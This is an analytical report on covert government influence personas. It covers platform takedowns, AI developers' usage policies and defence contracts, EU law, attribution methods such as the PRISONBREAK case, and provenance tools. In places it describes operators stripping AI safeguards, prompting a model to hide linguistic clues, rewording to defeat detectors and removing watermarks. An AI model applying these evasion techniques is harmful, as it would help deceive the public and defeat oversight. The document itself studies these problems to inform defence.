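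A takedown has no legal consequences in itself. Meta doesn't rule on whether a government broke international law, and the government can deny that the accounts were its own. The government loses the accounts, whatever it spent on them and perhaps some reputation. Sanctions and prosecutions must come from other governments, which may use a platform's evidence but don't have to act on it.

### Do the platforms treat governments alike?

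Most big platforms and AI developers are American, and critics often accuse them of exposing America's rivals more readily than its friends. Russia, Iran and China top Meta's totals, but this doesn't prove bias, since those countries may simply run more operations. Meta has removed networks that originated in 81 countries, including the Israeli one described in its latest report. It has also exposed people associated with the French and American militaries, which it would be unlikely to do if it only served American foreign policy.

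The American case does suggest that Meta uses its discretion differently for different states. Facebook's staff had identified military accounts in 2020, and Meta publicly took down a US network two years later. (Reuters' reporting doesn't establish how far the two sets of accounts overlapped.) The Pentagon's counterterrorism argument for sparing the accounts may have been a good one, but Meta would be very unlikely to consider a Russian official's request to spare a useful network. Its CIB policy has no exception for useful deception by anyone.

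A platform is more vulnerable to pressure from its own government than from Russia's. The US government can regulate Meta, buy from it, investigate it and appeal to its executives' patriotism. It can also say that the reasons for an operation are classified, which the company has no way to check. Facebook's complaint about the anti-vaccine campaign seems to have worked only when it reached a part of the government that was willing to listen. If the White House had wanted the campaign, Facebook could still have deleted the accounts, but it would have faced a public quarrel with the president.

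### What an AI developer can see

A platform usually sees a persona only after someone has built it, but a developer whose model runs on its own servers may see the planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports about a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI therefore learned about operations for which its model may never have written a post.

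An AI developer can see reports, target lists and instructions from a superior, which reveal intentions that a platform would have to infer from behaviour. But the developer usually can't see whether the posts appeared or whether anyone read them. Each company has information the other lacks, which is one reason OpenAI and Meta exchange tips.

A novelist could also ask for a reply in the voice of a 58-year-old nurse who dislikes the navy, so a single request from the official may reveal little about his purpose. It becomes clear when he pastes in Tomas's real comment, asks for forty more characters who all dislike the navy, or mentions the ministry's quarterly targets. A model that refused every request for an opinionated character would be useless for fiction, so developers have to look for patterns across an account. Anthropic tests its models on election requests with 300 harmful prompts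 and 300 legitimate ones, because a model can fail by refusing legitimate requests as well as by complying with harmful ones. In the 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. Anthropic separately tests resistance to influence operations that use fake personas.

Once a ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no account to close and no logs to read. The model's licence may forbid deceptive campaigns, but the developer won't learn of a breach unless someone else discovers it. If the ministry rents computers from a cloud company instead, that company might notice a breach, but it would have to look inside its customer's work to do so.

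Operators can also remove the safeguards, as US officials say those behind the agent-run campaigns of September 2026 mostly did. They probably lose little by using a weaker model, at least for short comments. In Hackenburg's experiments, training and instructions affected persuasion more than a model's size did. Developers' rules are therefore most effective against operators who are careless, lack technical staff or prefer a hosted model. These still include some state institutions, such as the three Iranian ones that used Claude.

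### What the developers forbid

The three largest American developers all prohibit deception in their public terms, but only one describes persona networks in detail.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (dated 12 November 2026 by ConductAtlas, which tracks company terms) forbids anyone to operate fake personas, outlets or organisations to mislead people about where a message comes from, how widely a view is shared, or whether they are talking to a human. It also forbids concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence opinion. Other clauses cover networks of supposedly independent websites, attempts to plant such material where other AI systems will find it, and the sale of any of these services. An official could tell from reading the policy that it forbids using Marta.

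OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, are broader and vaguer. They ban deceit, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying, and foreign or domestic election interference, but do not mention personas or influence operations. Even so, the ban on deceit seems to cover Marta, and OpenAI has closed many accounts that ran similar characters.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the three. Its ban on impersonation protects an individual "living or dead", so it doesn't cover Marta, who is invented. Google also prohibits "other deceptive actions" and claiming, in order to deceive, that a human alone created AI content. Marta's profile implies that claim but never states it. A reasonable reader would apply the policy to her, although Google evidently wrote it with other problems in mind.

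All three companies leave room for exceptions:

| Developer | Does the public rule cover an invented persona? | Who might get different terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, expressly | Certain government customers, if Anthropic considers the safeguards adequate |
| OpenAI | Yes, as a form of deceit | National security and intelligence users whom OpenAI approves, case by case |
| Google | Probably, as a deceptive action | Uses whose benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm; the Pentagon, by contract |

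### When the customer is the government

If the American command that runs 500 personas against the harbour lease wanted to use a commercial model to write the personas' comments, it would need a contract with different terms, because the public terms forbid this use.

OpenAI has published more about its government terms than most companies. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three restrictions in OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Covert influence abroad isn't among them. The accompanying principles, which OpenAI published in July 2026, also rule out uses that evade legal obligations or oversight, but they "do not categorically exclude" intelligence operations or military ones, whether offensive or defensive.

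The harbour network could meet those conditions. US law allows it if the right officials authorise it and notify the right committees, and the department's contract permits "all lawful purposes". There is no public evidence that OpenAI has approved such an operation, and it might refuse because of its ban on deceit, but none of the published government terms would require it to refuse. An operation designed to influence Americans would not be lawful, because the statutes forbid the Pentagon to fund one.

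OpenAI keeps some ability to monitor use. It describes the agreement as cloud-only, with safety systems that it runs and updates itself. Under the principles, however, its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

Google seems to have kept less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed that the Pentagon may put Google's model to "all lawful use", including in classified settings. It also relayed a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage". According to Fortune (2026), xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted terms similar to Google's and OpenAI's.

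Anthropic refused, and its experience is a warning to any developer that wants to keep a limit its government dislikes. In a 2024 post, Anthropic said selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, including to identify other countries' covert influence campaigns, but it kept its restrictions on disinformation campaigns. It later loosened its terms for national security customers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, mentions two remaining bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It is unclear whether the disinformation restrictions remained in the military contract.

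In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept it. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline, and within days he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its removal within 180 days. On 27 August, a district judge blocked the wider campaign against the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the military free to choose another supplier. A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

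That dispute was about weapons and surveillance, and no one has reported a similar one over personas. But "any lawful use" includes any covert personas the law allows, so a company that wanted to prohibit their use abroad would face the same demand. Even if it persuaded the public, it might lose the customer to a competitor with more permissive terms.

These contracts also let AI developers openly give friendly governments different terms. Meta's rule is neutral on paper, so critics who allege unequal treatment have to look for bias in how Meta applies it. OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, and gives the United States a "distinctive role". A Chinese contractor who asks ChatGPT to create personas posing as local residents loses the account, while an American command could at least apply for approval.

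OpenAI's defence is that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than unaccountable regimes or a few private companies. This is a serious argument, since it is hard to see why a company's executives should be able to overrule an elected government on what its army may lawfully do. But it is weaker for covert personas than for most military uses, because the public that is supposed to hold the government accountable doesn't know about the personas, and the people they deceive can't vote in that government's elections.

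### What European law adds

The EU regulates the companies directly. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and must consider fake accounts and automated manipulation when they do. They must also keep a searchable archive of their ads that shows who paid for each one, with entries kept for at least a year after the ad last ran. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

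The Commission has used these powers. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over suspected foreign interference, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over how it had handled the risk of coordinated manipulation. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because of defects in X's advertising archive. Neither case imposed obligations or penalties on the government suspected of running the accounts in Romania. The Act doesn't forbid a ministry to create a persona such as Marta, but the Commission can penalise a platform for doing too little about such personas. This gives the platform a reason to look for them even when its own government would prefer that it didn't.

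The EU's AI Act comes closer to the persona itself. Article 50 requires the following:

- Developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can read.
- Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
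- Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed that summer gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The duties can also apply to operators outside Europe if people in the EU use or receive the output.

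If Tomas lives in the EU, the Act's duties protect him less than one would expect. When an official reads and approves each of Marta's replies, it is debatable whether Tomas is interacting directly with an AI system. The official's review may also satisfy part of the exception for text, though a ministry that hides its role would struggle to show that it takes editorial responsibility. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events. That plainly covers a fake video of the mayor, but it may not cover Marta's portrait, because she doesn't exist. The duties apply much more clearly to an autonomous agent. If nobody reviews the replies, Tomas is interacting directly with an AI system, and whoever built the agent should have made sure that he knew.

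An official could therefore comply with Article 50 fairly cheaply by hiring someone to approve the drafts. Their review might still be worthwhile, since it limits how many conversations a ministry can run, but Tomas would learn nothing from it.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. So a contractor that runs personas for an army has as good a claim to the exclusion as the army itself. A provincial government that pays for comments about electricity bills would have a weaker claim, as would a ministry that uses the same system for both tourism advertising and Marta. The exclusion wouldn't release a commercial developer from its duties for a product it sells to the general public, so the developer might still have to ensure that its model marks the text it writes for a soldier.

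Member states insisted on the exclusion because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. The exclusion covers their own operations as well as those of foreign governments, so an EU intelligence service that used an AI persona to influence voters in another country would not have to disclose this to them under Article 50.

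## How well can outsiders tell who is behind a persona?

When a government doesn't disclose its personas, other people have to work out whose they are. Suppose Tomas grows suspicious of Marta, the invented nurse, and asks a journalist whether she is "a foreign bot". That combines four questions:

- Is the account false, in that nobody matches the person it describes?
- Does AI write its posts or run it?
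- Who operates it?
- Is a state legally responsible for what it does?

The answers can differ. A real pensioner who writes badly may draft every comment with a chatbot, which makes the account AI-written but honest. A teenager could write Marta's posts without AI or any government involvement. A journalist could prove that a company ran her account without learning who paid the company.

### Who holds the evidence

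| Evidence | Who holds it | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up, login and payment records | Platforms, banks, and authorities that can compel them | Whether accounts share an operator, and sometimes who that is | Operators use proxies and buy accounts from others |
| Shared web domains, servers and tracking codes | Partly public; hosting companies and registrars hold the rest | A common operator or contractor | One contractor may serve several clients |
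| Timing of posts | Anyone who can collect them | Coordination, working hours, advance knowledge of events | Software can post at any hour |
| Language | Anyone who reads the posts | The operator's native language, use of AI | AI can remove mistakes or add them |
| Leaked documents | Whoever obtained them | Clients, budgets and orders | Forgery, or a contractor's boasting |
| An AI developer's logs | The developer | Use of AI, purpose, sometimes the employer | They cover only one company's models |

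Public evidence mostly helps answer the first three questions. A shared advertising account, for example, tied the seven American news sites to a contractor but not to a particular command. Legal responsibility usually depends on who gave which orders, and outsiders rarely see those orders unless someone leaks them or an operator enters them into a chatbot.

The fake Burke Institute illustrates how much more a developer can see than a reader. A careful reader could have noticed that an article on its website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", probably a machine translation. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call that coalition of red, yellow and green parties the traffic-light coalition. Only OpenAI could see that people promoting the institute wrote their requests in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that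 they were Russian, and connected through VPNs. But a handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are state personas, and its detector catches 95% of the personas and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It would flag 950 personas and 9,990 other accounts, so about 9% of the flagged accounts would be state personas.

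The detector flags 950 personas and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts, or 9,990 accounts, so just under 9% of its 10,940 flags are right. Because personas are so rare, a small error rate among honest accounts produces far more false flags than correct ones. For even half the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest account in 1,000.

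Platforms face a similar problem with ordinary moderation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put mistaken removals at less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content, but at about one in ten of the pieces it removed. (Those figures concern posts, not personas.)

Grouping accounts into networks can make detection much more accurate. Suppose the platform sorts its accounts into groups of 50 that share something unusual, such as a device or an obscure email domain, and the 1,000 personas fill 20 of those groups. The detector will flag 47 or 48 accounts in a typical group of personas, and none or one in a typical group of genuine accounts. If the platform investigates only groups with at least ten flags, it will find all 20 networks and almost certainly won't investigate any group of genuine accounts.

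This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. Fifty members of an emigrants' club might all use the same translation tool and share the same articles every morning. A detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge most of them, and the club will look like a network. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that viral trends and shared identities can line up people's activity without any deliberate strategy.

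### Tests on AI-written accounts

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on the resulting text. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the best detector scored 0.97 on single posts from their own data but only about 0.72 on single posts from real Twitter bots it had not seen before.

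Detection worked much better on whole accounts. When the researchers averaged the scores of all an account's posts, the best detector reached 0.989 on the same Twitter bots, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. So a few weeks of Marta's comments might reveal that a model wrote them, even though a single comment reveals little.

Those bots were easy to detect, however. They predated the current generation of models, and researchers had found them because their own posts revealed that they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that text from the larger of their two models was harder to detect, and they oppose using their detectors to ban accounts automatically. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues more generally that standard benchmarks for bot detection often overstate detectors' performance, and that detectors often fail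 as the bots' personas evolve.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well whole campaigns can be detected. They added AI-written channels to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, so they knew which channels were false. Each false channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed an invented story.

The traditional methods were easy to defeat, using changes that take an operator with a language model no extra effort. A search for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance once each channel reworded the message. A search for simultaneous posting failed when the channels spread their posts over six hours, and a search for shared links failed when the campaign dropped the links.

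A method that compares the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, detected every campaign that posted its story four times a day. It was less reliable at detecting campaigns that posted vaguer stories once a day. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious was wrongly flagged.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then lowered the threshold until the detector caught 80% of the channels in one of these quiet campaigns. At that threshold, it also flagged about 17% of the real channels overall, but the rate was 27% for channels aligned with Iran, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels. The detector tended to flag outlets that repeat the same sources. A government that relied on it could unintentionally accuse one political community far more often than another.

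Meta was more optimistic in August 2026. It judged that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled operations, because operators find it hard to hide every behavioural signal, technical trace and connection between accounts. This is plausible, since Meta can see logins, devices and payments that the Telegram researchers couldn't. But Meta based its assessment only on networks it had caught, and it expects the defenders' advantage to be temporary.

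Ordinary readers have even less evidence of who is behind a persona. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a contest in which students from 18 Australian universities built AI bots to sway a simulated election. In surveys, the students were no more confident afterwards that they could spot bots, though confidence is a poor measure of skill.

Detection may also get harder as honest people write more with AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with AI-written imitations, the background posts became about 40 times more alike by their measure, and every detector failed.

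### PRISONBREAK

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best public example of how far outsiders can get without a platform's records. It examines PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 X accounts that posed as Iranians and urged other Iranians to overthrow their government.

Investigators concluded with high confidence that the accounts were false and coordinated. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after the start of January 2025. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came through X's desktop site, which is unusual because most people use X on their phones. Posting times matched a working day in the Middle East, and many of the profile photos also appeared on Pinterest.

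The network certainly used AI to make videos; in one, a singer's neck tattoo disappears and reappears. But the study doesn't establish that AI ran the accounts, and their office hours suggest that people did.

The most important evidence about the operator comes from one hour on 23 June 2025, when Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, which holds many political prisoners. In Tehran time:

1. The strikes began at 11:17, according to Human Rights Watch.
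2. At 11:52, a PRISONBREAK account mentioned the bombing.
3. At 12:05, another account posted an AI-generated video of the prison entrance being hit. Several international news outlets republished it as real.
4. About a minute later, the first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find appeared on X.
5. The strikes ended at 12:18.
6. From 12:36, the network told people that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners.

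Fittarelli and colleagues infer that the operators probably knew about the strike in advance. To identify them, Citizen Lab compared ten pieces of evidence with three hypotheses:

| Who ran PRISONBREAK? | Evidence that fits | Could go either way | Evidence against | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Israeli government, directly or through a contractor | 10 | 0 | 0 | High |
| The US government | 3 | 6 | 1 | Medium-high |
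| Another government | 3 | 2 | 5 | Low |

The pieces of evidence differ greatly in value, so these totals aren't scores. Fluent Persian and skilled use of AI fit all three hypotheses, so neither helps to choose between them. The Israeli foreign minister reposted the fake video about an hour after it appeared, but journalists had believed it too. The resemblance to campaigns that a press investigation had attributed to Israel counts only as far as that investigation can be trusted.

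Advance knowledge of the strikes is the strongest evidence because few governments could have had it. But the video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and the researchers concede that a professional team could conceivably have made it in that time. This kind of evidence will become weaker as video tools get faster.

Citizen Lab's case against American responsibility is also less settled than its text suggests. In the text, Citizen Lab describes the posting hours, the minister's repost and the network's promotion of a pro-Israel account as inconsistent with American responsibility, but in its table it marks all three as evidence that could count for or against it. Every hypothesis in the table also involves a government. A private group of Iranian exiles might have had the same aims and language, although it would have been much less likely to know about the strike.

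Citizen Lab thinks an Israeli agency, or a contractor working under its close supervision, most likely ran the network, but says it can't attribute it conclusively because researchers have no access to critical account data. It sent X a list of the accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when it published the study.

### When is a state responsible?

Knowing for certain who operates a persona wouldn't settle whether a state is legally responsible for it. The standard rules on state responsibility are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. International courts treat many of the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty.

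A state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their instructions. Organs include ministries, armies, intelligence agencies and local governments. If the Iranian culture ministry's own staff run a persona, Iran is responsible for what the persona does. ANO Dialog is a harder case because it is a non-profit. The Moscow city government, a state organ, founded it, but that doesn't automatically make it a state organ too.

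Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of private people and firms if they acted on its instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In the *Nicaragua* case, it did not hold the United States responsible for all the American-backed rebels' abuses, because it lacked proof that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in which they occurred. The Court confirmed this test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

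The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but only for organised armed groups. It still required specific instructions or later public approval for private individuals. The looser test would therefore do little to help prove a case against a marketing firm's client.

Suppose Marta's ministry hires a firm to "reduce enthusiasm for the election" in Tomas's country. The firm runs 5,000 personas, and one of its managers decides to announce a false polling date. To hold the state responsible, Tomas's government has to connect the accounts to the firm, the firm to the ministry, and the ministry to the false date. Domains and login records may link the accounts to the firm. A bank transfer may link the firm to the ministry, unless the ministry also buys tourism advertising from the firm and the payment could have been for that. Linking the ministry to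 the false date requires something like an email ordering or approving the announcement.

The commission's commentary on Article 8 helps a little when a contractor goes beyond its instructions. The test is whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it. Spreading a false polling date is arguably incidental to a contract to lower turnout. But it will be very hard to hold a ministry responsible if it writes "improve regional understanding" in the contract and says what it really wants in private conversation.

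Investigators often lose the trail well before that point, as they did with LKM's customers. Meta thinks the freelancers behind the French and Spanish Pages were probably working for Russian individuals who wanted to hide the network's origin. That does not establish that the Russian state was involved. Extra contractors cost little, and each one adds a connection that investigators must prove.

A state can also become responsible by acknowledging and adopting conduct as its own, which sponsors of covert personas avoid doing. The Israeli minister's repost would fall far short of this, because he shared a video without endorsing the network behind it. Besides attribution, the legal case requires that the conduct break a rule, and expressing opinions about voting probably doesn't.

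### False flags and wrong accusations

In a false-flag operation, the operators leave clues that point to somebody else. The operators of the Burke Institute, for example, claimed a street address in Israel. Meta also found overlaps between a recent Russian network and one it had earlier linked to false-flag street stunts in Germany and France.

AI makes it easier to plant false clues about who runs a persona. An operator could ask a model to write English with a Persian speaker's typical mistakes, then schedule the posts for office hours in Tehran so that investigators blame Iran. Skill is also a less useful clue. Anthropic says sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is responsible for a cyber operation, because AI lets lone operators do work that used to require a well-resourced state. The same is probably true of persona networks.

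Investigators should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Someone who wanted to frame Israel for PRISONBREAK could easily have copied its working hours and promoted a pro-Israel account, but would have found it much harder to learn about a secret air strike. Payment records that go back several years are also hard to invent.

A weak match can still be worth reporting if the investigator explains how weak it is. OpenAI noticed that an account in a Chinese operation had posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts in an earlier operation. It said the overlap was not enough to conclusively connect the two.

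Wrong accusations harm real people. In April 2018, after British officials described an account called Ian56 as a Russian bot, the man who ran it appeared on Sky News under his own name to show that he existed. A dissident who needs a pseudonym can't safely do the same, and a government that dislikes her has a strong motive to call her a foreign persona.

A detector can also mistake people persuaded by a campaign for part of it. In the simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, some ordinary channels repeated a campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as suspicious. If Marta persuaded Tomas and he started repeating her arguments about rents, he might look like another of the ministry's personas.

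Exaggerated accusations can also serve a hostile state's aims. *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'* (Peterson, 2022) reported Meta's concern about efforts to create unjustified fears about the security of US elections.

### Who makes attributions public?

Governments can sometimes establish who gave an order by combining platform evidence with intercepted messages, bank records and informants. But since 2025 the United States has dismantled much of the system it used to tell the public about foreign campaigns. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had succeeded the State Department's Global Engagement Center. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated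 the intelligence agencies' work on the subject, and said other offices would take over its core functions.

The administration argued that such offices had helped to suppress Americans' lawful speech. That risk is real, because a list of suspected foreign accounts will usually include some that belong to American citizens. American officials continued to attribute campaigns after the offices closed. They blamed China and Iran for the agent-run campaigns of September 2026, but did so anonymously rather than in a published report.

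France set up an agency, VIGINUM, in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. It publishes technical reports on particular campaigns. In May 2025 it described 77 operations by Storm-1516, a Russian network that spreads staged videos through fake news sites and paid influencers. In September 2025 the foreign ministry opened an X account, French Response, to rebut hostile claims. The reports are more useful to outsiders than the rebuttals because other researchers can check the accounts and domains named in them.

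The EU's diplomatic service has published annual reports on foreign information manipulation since 2023. Its 2025 report classified channels as official, state-controlled, state-linked or merely state-aligned. This is a sensible way to avoid treating every sympathetic website as Kremlin-controlled. In November 2025 the European Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to help member states share what they find.

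All these bodies look for interference by foreign governments. VIGINUM has no mandate to investigate personas the French army might run in Africa, and the EU's reports have concentrated on Russia and China.

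## Which disclosure and attribution commitments could be verified?

Suppose the ministry that invented Marta promises to disclose what it runs online. It can easily prove that an account is its own, for example by posting a code there that also appears on its official website, but it can hardly prove that it has no others. An inspector could search every computer in the building and still miss personas running on a contractor's laptop in another city.

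Outsiders can check many disclosure commitments, but they can rarely confirm that a state has kept a promise not to use personas. This makes personas harder to limit than many weapons. Satellites can count missile silos because silos are large and stay in place, whereas a persona costs very little to create and its operator can delete it in seconds. Outsiders can sometimes catch a state breaking a promise to abstain, since a single persona with solid attribution disproves the state's claim that it uses none.

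### Naming the sponsor

The least demanding promise would be to name the sponsor on every website and advertisement that a government pays for. Readers can check this on any site whose funding they already know about, but the wording matters. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz, the two American news sites, disclose their US budget funding only behind a link and without naming the military. They would probably satisfy a promise to "disclose government funding". A stricter promise would require the agency's name on every page, social media profile and ad. Anyone could write a program to check for it.

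A government that wanted to cheat would leave some sites undeclared. Advertising archives and hosting companies hold much of the evidence that could expose those sites, so a careful government would advertise on X, which has no advertising archive. A government that declares all its sites gives up the appearance of independence. It may lose few readers as a result, judging by the followings of the US military's openly declared accounts. It would lose more in a country where people can be arrested for reading a foreign army's news site.

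A government could publish a register of its official accounts and the contractors that run them. The register would be most useful after researchers found a suspicious account. If they traced it to a listed contractor but the account wasn't listed, the government would have a specific omission to explain. Without a register, a spokesman can decline to comment, as the Pentagon's did in 2022.

Omissions from a register of contractors would be hard to detect, because the government and its contractors hold most of the evidence. They could leave out classified contracts or pass the work to an unlisted subcontractor. Honest disclosure also creates a security risk, because hackers and hostile governments could use the list to choose targets. Listing companies but not individual employees would reduce that risk.

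### What a signature proves

A government could also sign its official photos and videos. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. It works roughly like this:

1. The camera or program that makes a file attaches a manifest, a set of statements about where the file came from and how somebody edited it.
2. The program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and puts it in the manifest.
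3. The signer locks the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate connects that key to the signer. C2PA (2025) uses an existing certificate standard, the same one that secures websites.
4. Anyone with the right software can check the signature and compute the hash again. If someone has altered the file or the manifest, the check fails.

A successful check proves that the signer made those statements about that exact file, but not that the statements are true. A ministry can sign a video full of lies. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) points out that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

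Signatures would still help against forgeries of official material. In the fake surrender that Jensen and Crockett describe, the commander could have checked whether his own defence staff had signed the video. Some recent bills would require state agencies to add provenance to all the media they publish. The burden on a government is small. It needs the software, has to protect its keys, and loses the chance to disown an embarrassing video later.

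The promise doesn't help with covert material, which the ministry would leave unsigned. C2PA's system is opt-in and, according to its security documentation, offers no protection against someone removing a manifest completely. Most honest files are also unsigned, so Tomas can't conclude anything from the missing signature on Marta's portrait. Her comments are harder still to verify, because the secure format works for text only in files such as PDFs and Office documents.

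Young and colleagues recommend embedding an invisible identifier in the file, so that software can recover a missing manifest from a database. They also warn about "reversal" attacks, which make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. For example, a government whose soldiers appear in a genuine video of a massacre could add a marker suggesting that AI made the video.

### Why watermarks fail against a state with its own model

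A watermark is a pattern in the content that software can detect but people normally can't. An image generator might very slightly change the colours of many pixels. A text generator can favour certain words according to a secret rule, so that a long passage contains more of them than chance would explain.

The generator has to add the watermark, and a state that runs its own model controls the generator. It can download an open-weight model and delete the step that adds the watermark. A state that prefers a commercial model can have a second model reword the output. Young and colleagues report that rewording threatens every method of watermarking text, and that detection gets worse on short passages like Marta's.

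Images hold a watermark better, but researchers have removed some with near-perfect success and little loss of quality. California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues think it isn't feasible, and expect sophisticated attackers, such as nation states, to defeat provenance, watermarks and databases of known files.

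A legal duty to keep the marks has another weakness when the government is the user. China's rules on synthetic content forbid organisations and individuals to delete AI labels, but if a provincial government's contractor deletes them from personas aimed at Americans, only the Chinese authorities can enforce the rule. The EU's labelling rules have a different gap because they exclude national security. Even if a watermark survives, it only helps to identify the model, and many people use the same model.

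### Proving that a person exists

Platforms could instead ask users to prove they are real people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way for users to do this without giving their names.

*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such systems, describes three parties: the user, an issuer and the service that requires proof. The issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, perhaps by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris. The user's phone stores the credential. When the service requests proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing anything else about the owner. The service can also give each credential one pseudonym, which lets it detect when the same person tries to open a second account.

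The credential proves that a real person enrolled at some point, but not that the person writes the posts or lives where the profile claims. An official could open Marta's account with his own credential and use a model to write every post. The main benefit is that the ministry would have to buy, borrow or steal 5,000 credentials to run 5,000 personas.

Unlike an ordinary fraudster, a state can issue passports. If the credential issuer accepts that state's documents, the ministry can get credentials for 5,000 citizens who don't exist by printing their papers. Because the credentials hide nationality along with everything else, those citizens could all claim to live in Tomas's town. An iris scan would make this harder, since the ministry would need 5,000 real people to scan. Accepting only local documents would also help, but it would exclude emigrants and many refugees.

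Identity verification places a heavy burden on people who need to hide. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, that biometrics create privacy risks and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They also say that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and suggest allowing people to post anonymously after verification. That would protect a dissident from the platform, but if her government is the only issuer of credentials, it could refuse her one.

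Content provenance carries similar risks. A signed photo of police violence is stronger evidence if it records the time and place, but those details could identify the photographer. C2PA lets signers leave out some sensitive data, but the World Privacy Forum warns that companies could override such protections in practice. It also points out that C2PA's own study of potential harms recognises that the technology could help to suppress speech.

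Making either system optional limits the harm, but Marta's operators could then decline to use it, as could millions of honest users. A compulsory system would inconvenience the ministry but could also silence some of the people the ministry wants to silence.

### Promises not to pretend

A state might instead promise that its personas will never pose as medics, aid workers or journalists. Once investigators expose a persona and connect it to the state, its biography usually makes a breach easy to see. Iran's invented Western reporters, for example, plainly claimed to be journalists. The people a persona contacted and the platform it used hold most of the evidence.

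The definition would need care, because a ministry could argue that a persona like Marta, a retired nurse, doesn't count, or it could replace "doctor" with "health blogger". A clear rule would cover any persona that claims past or present medical, humanitarian or journalistic work to gain credibility.

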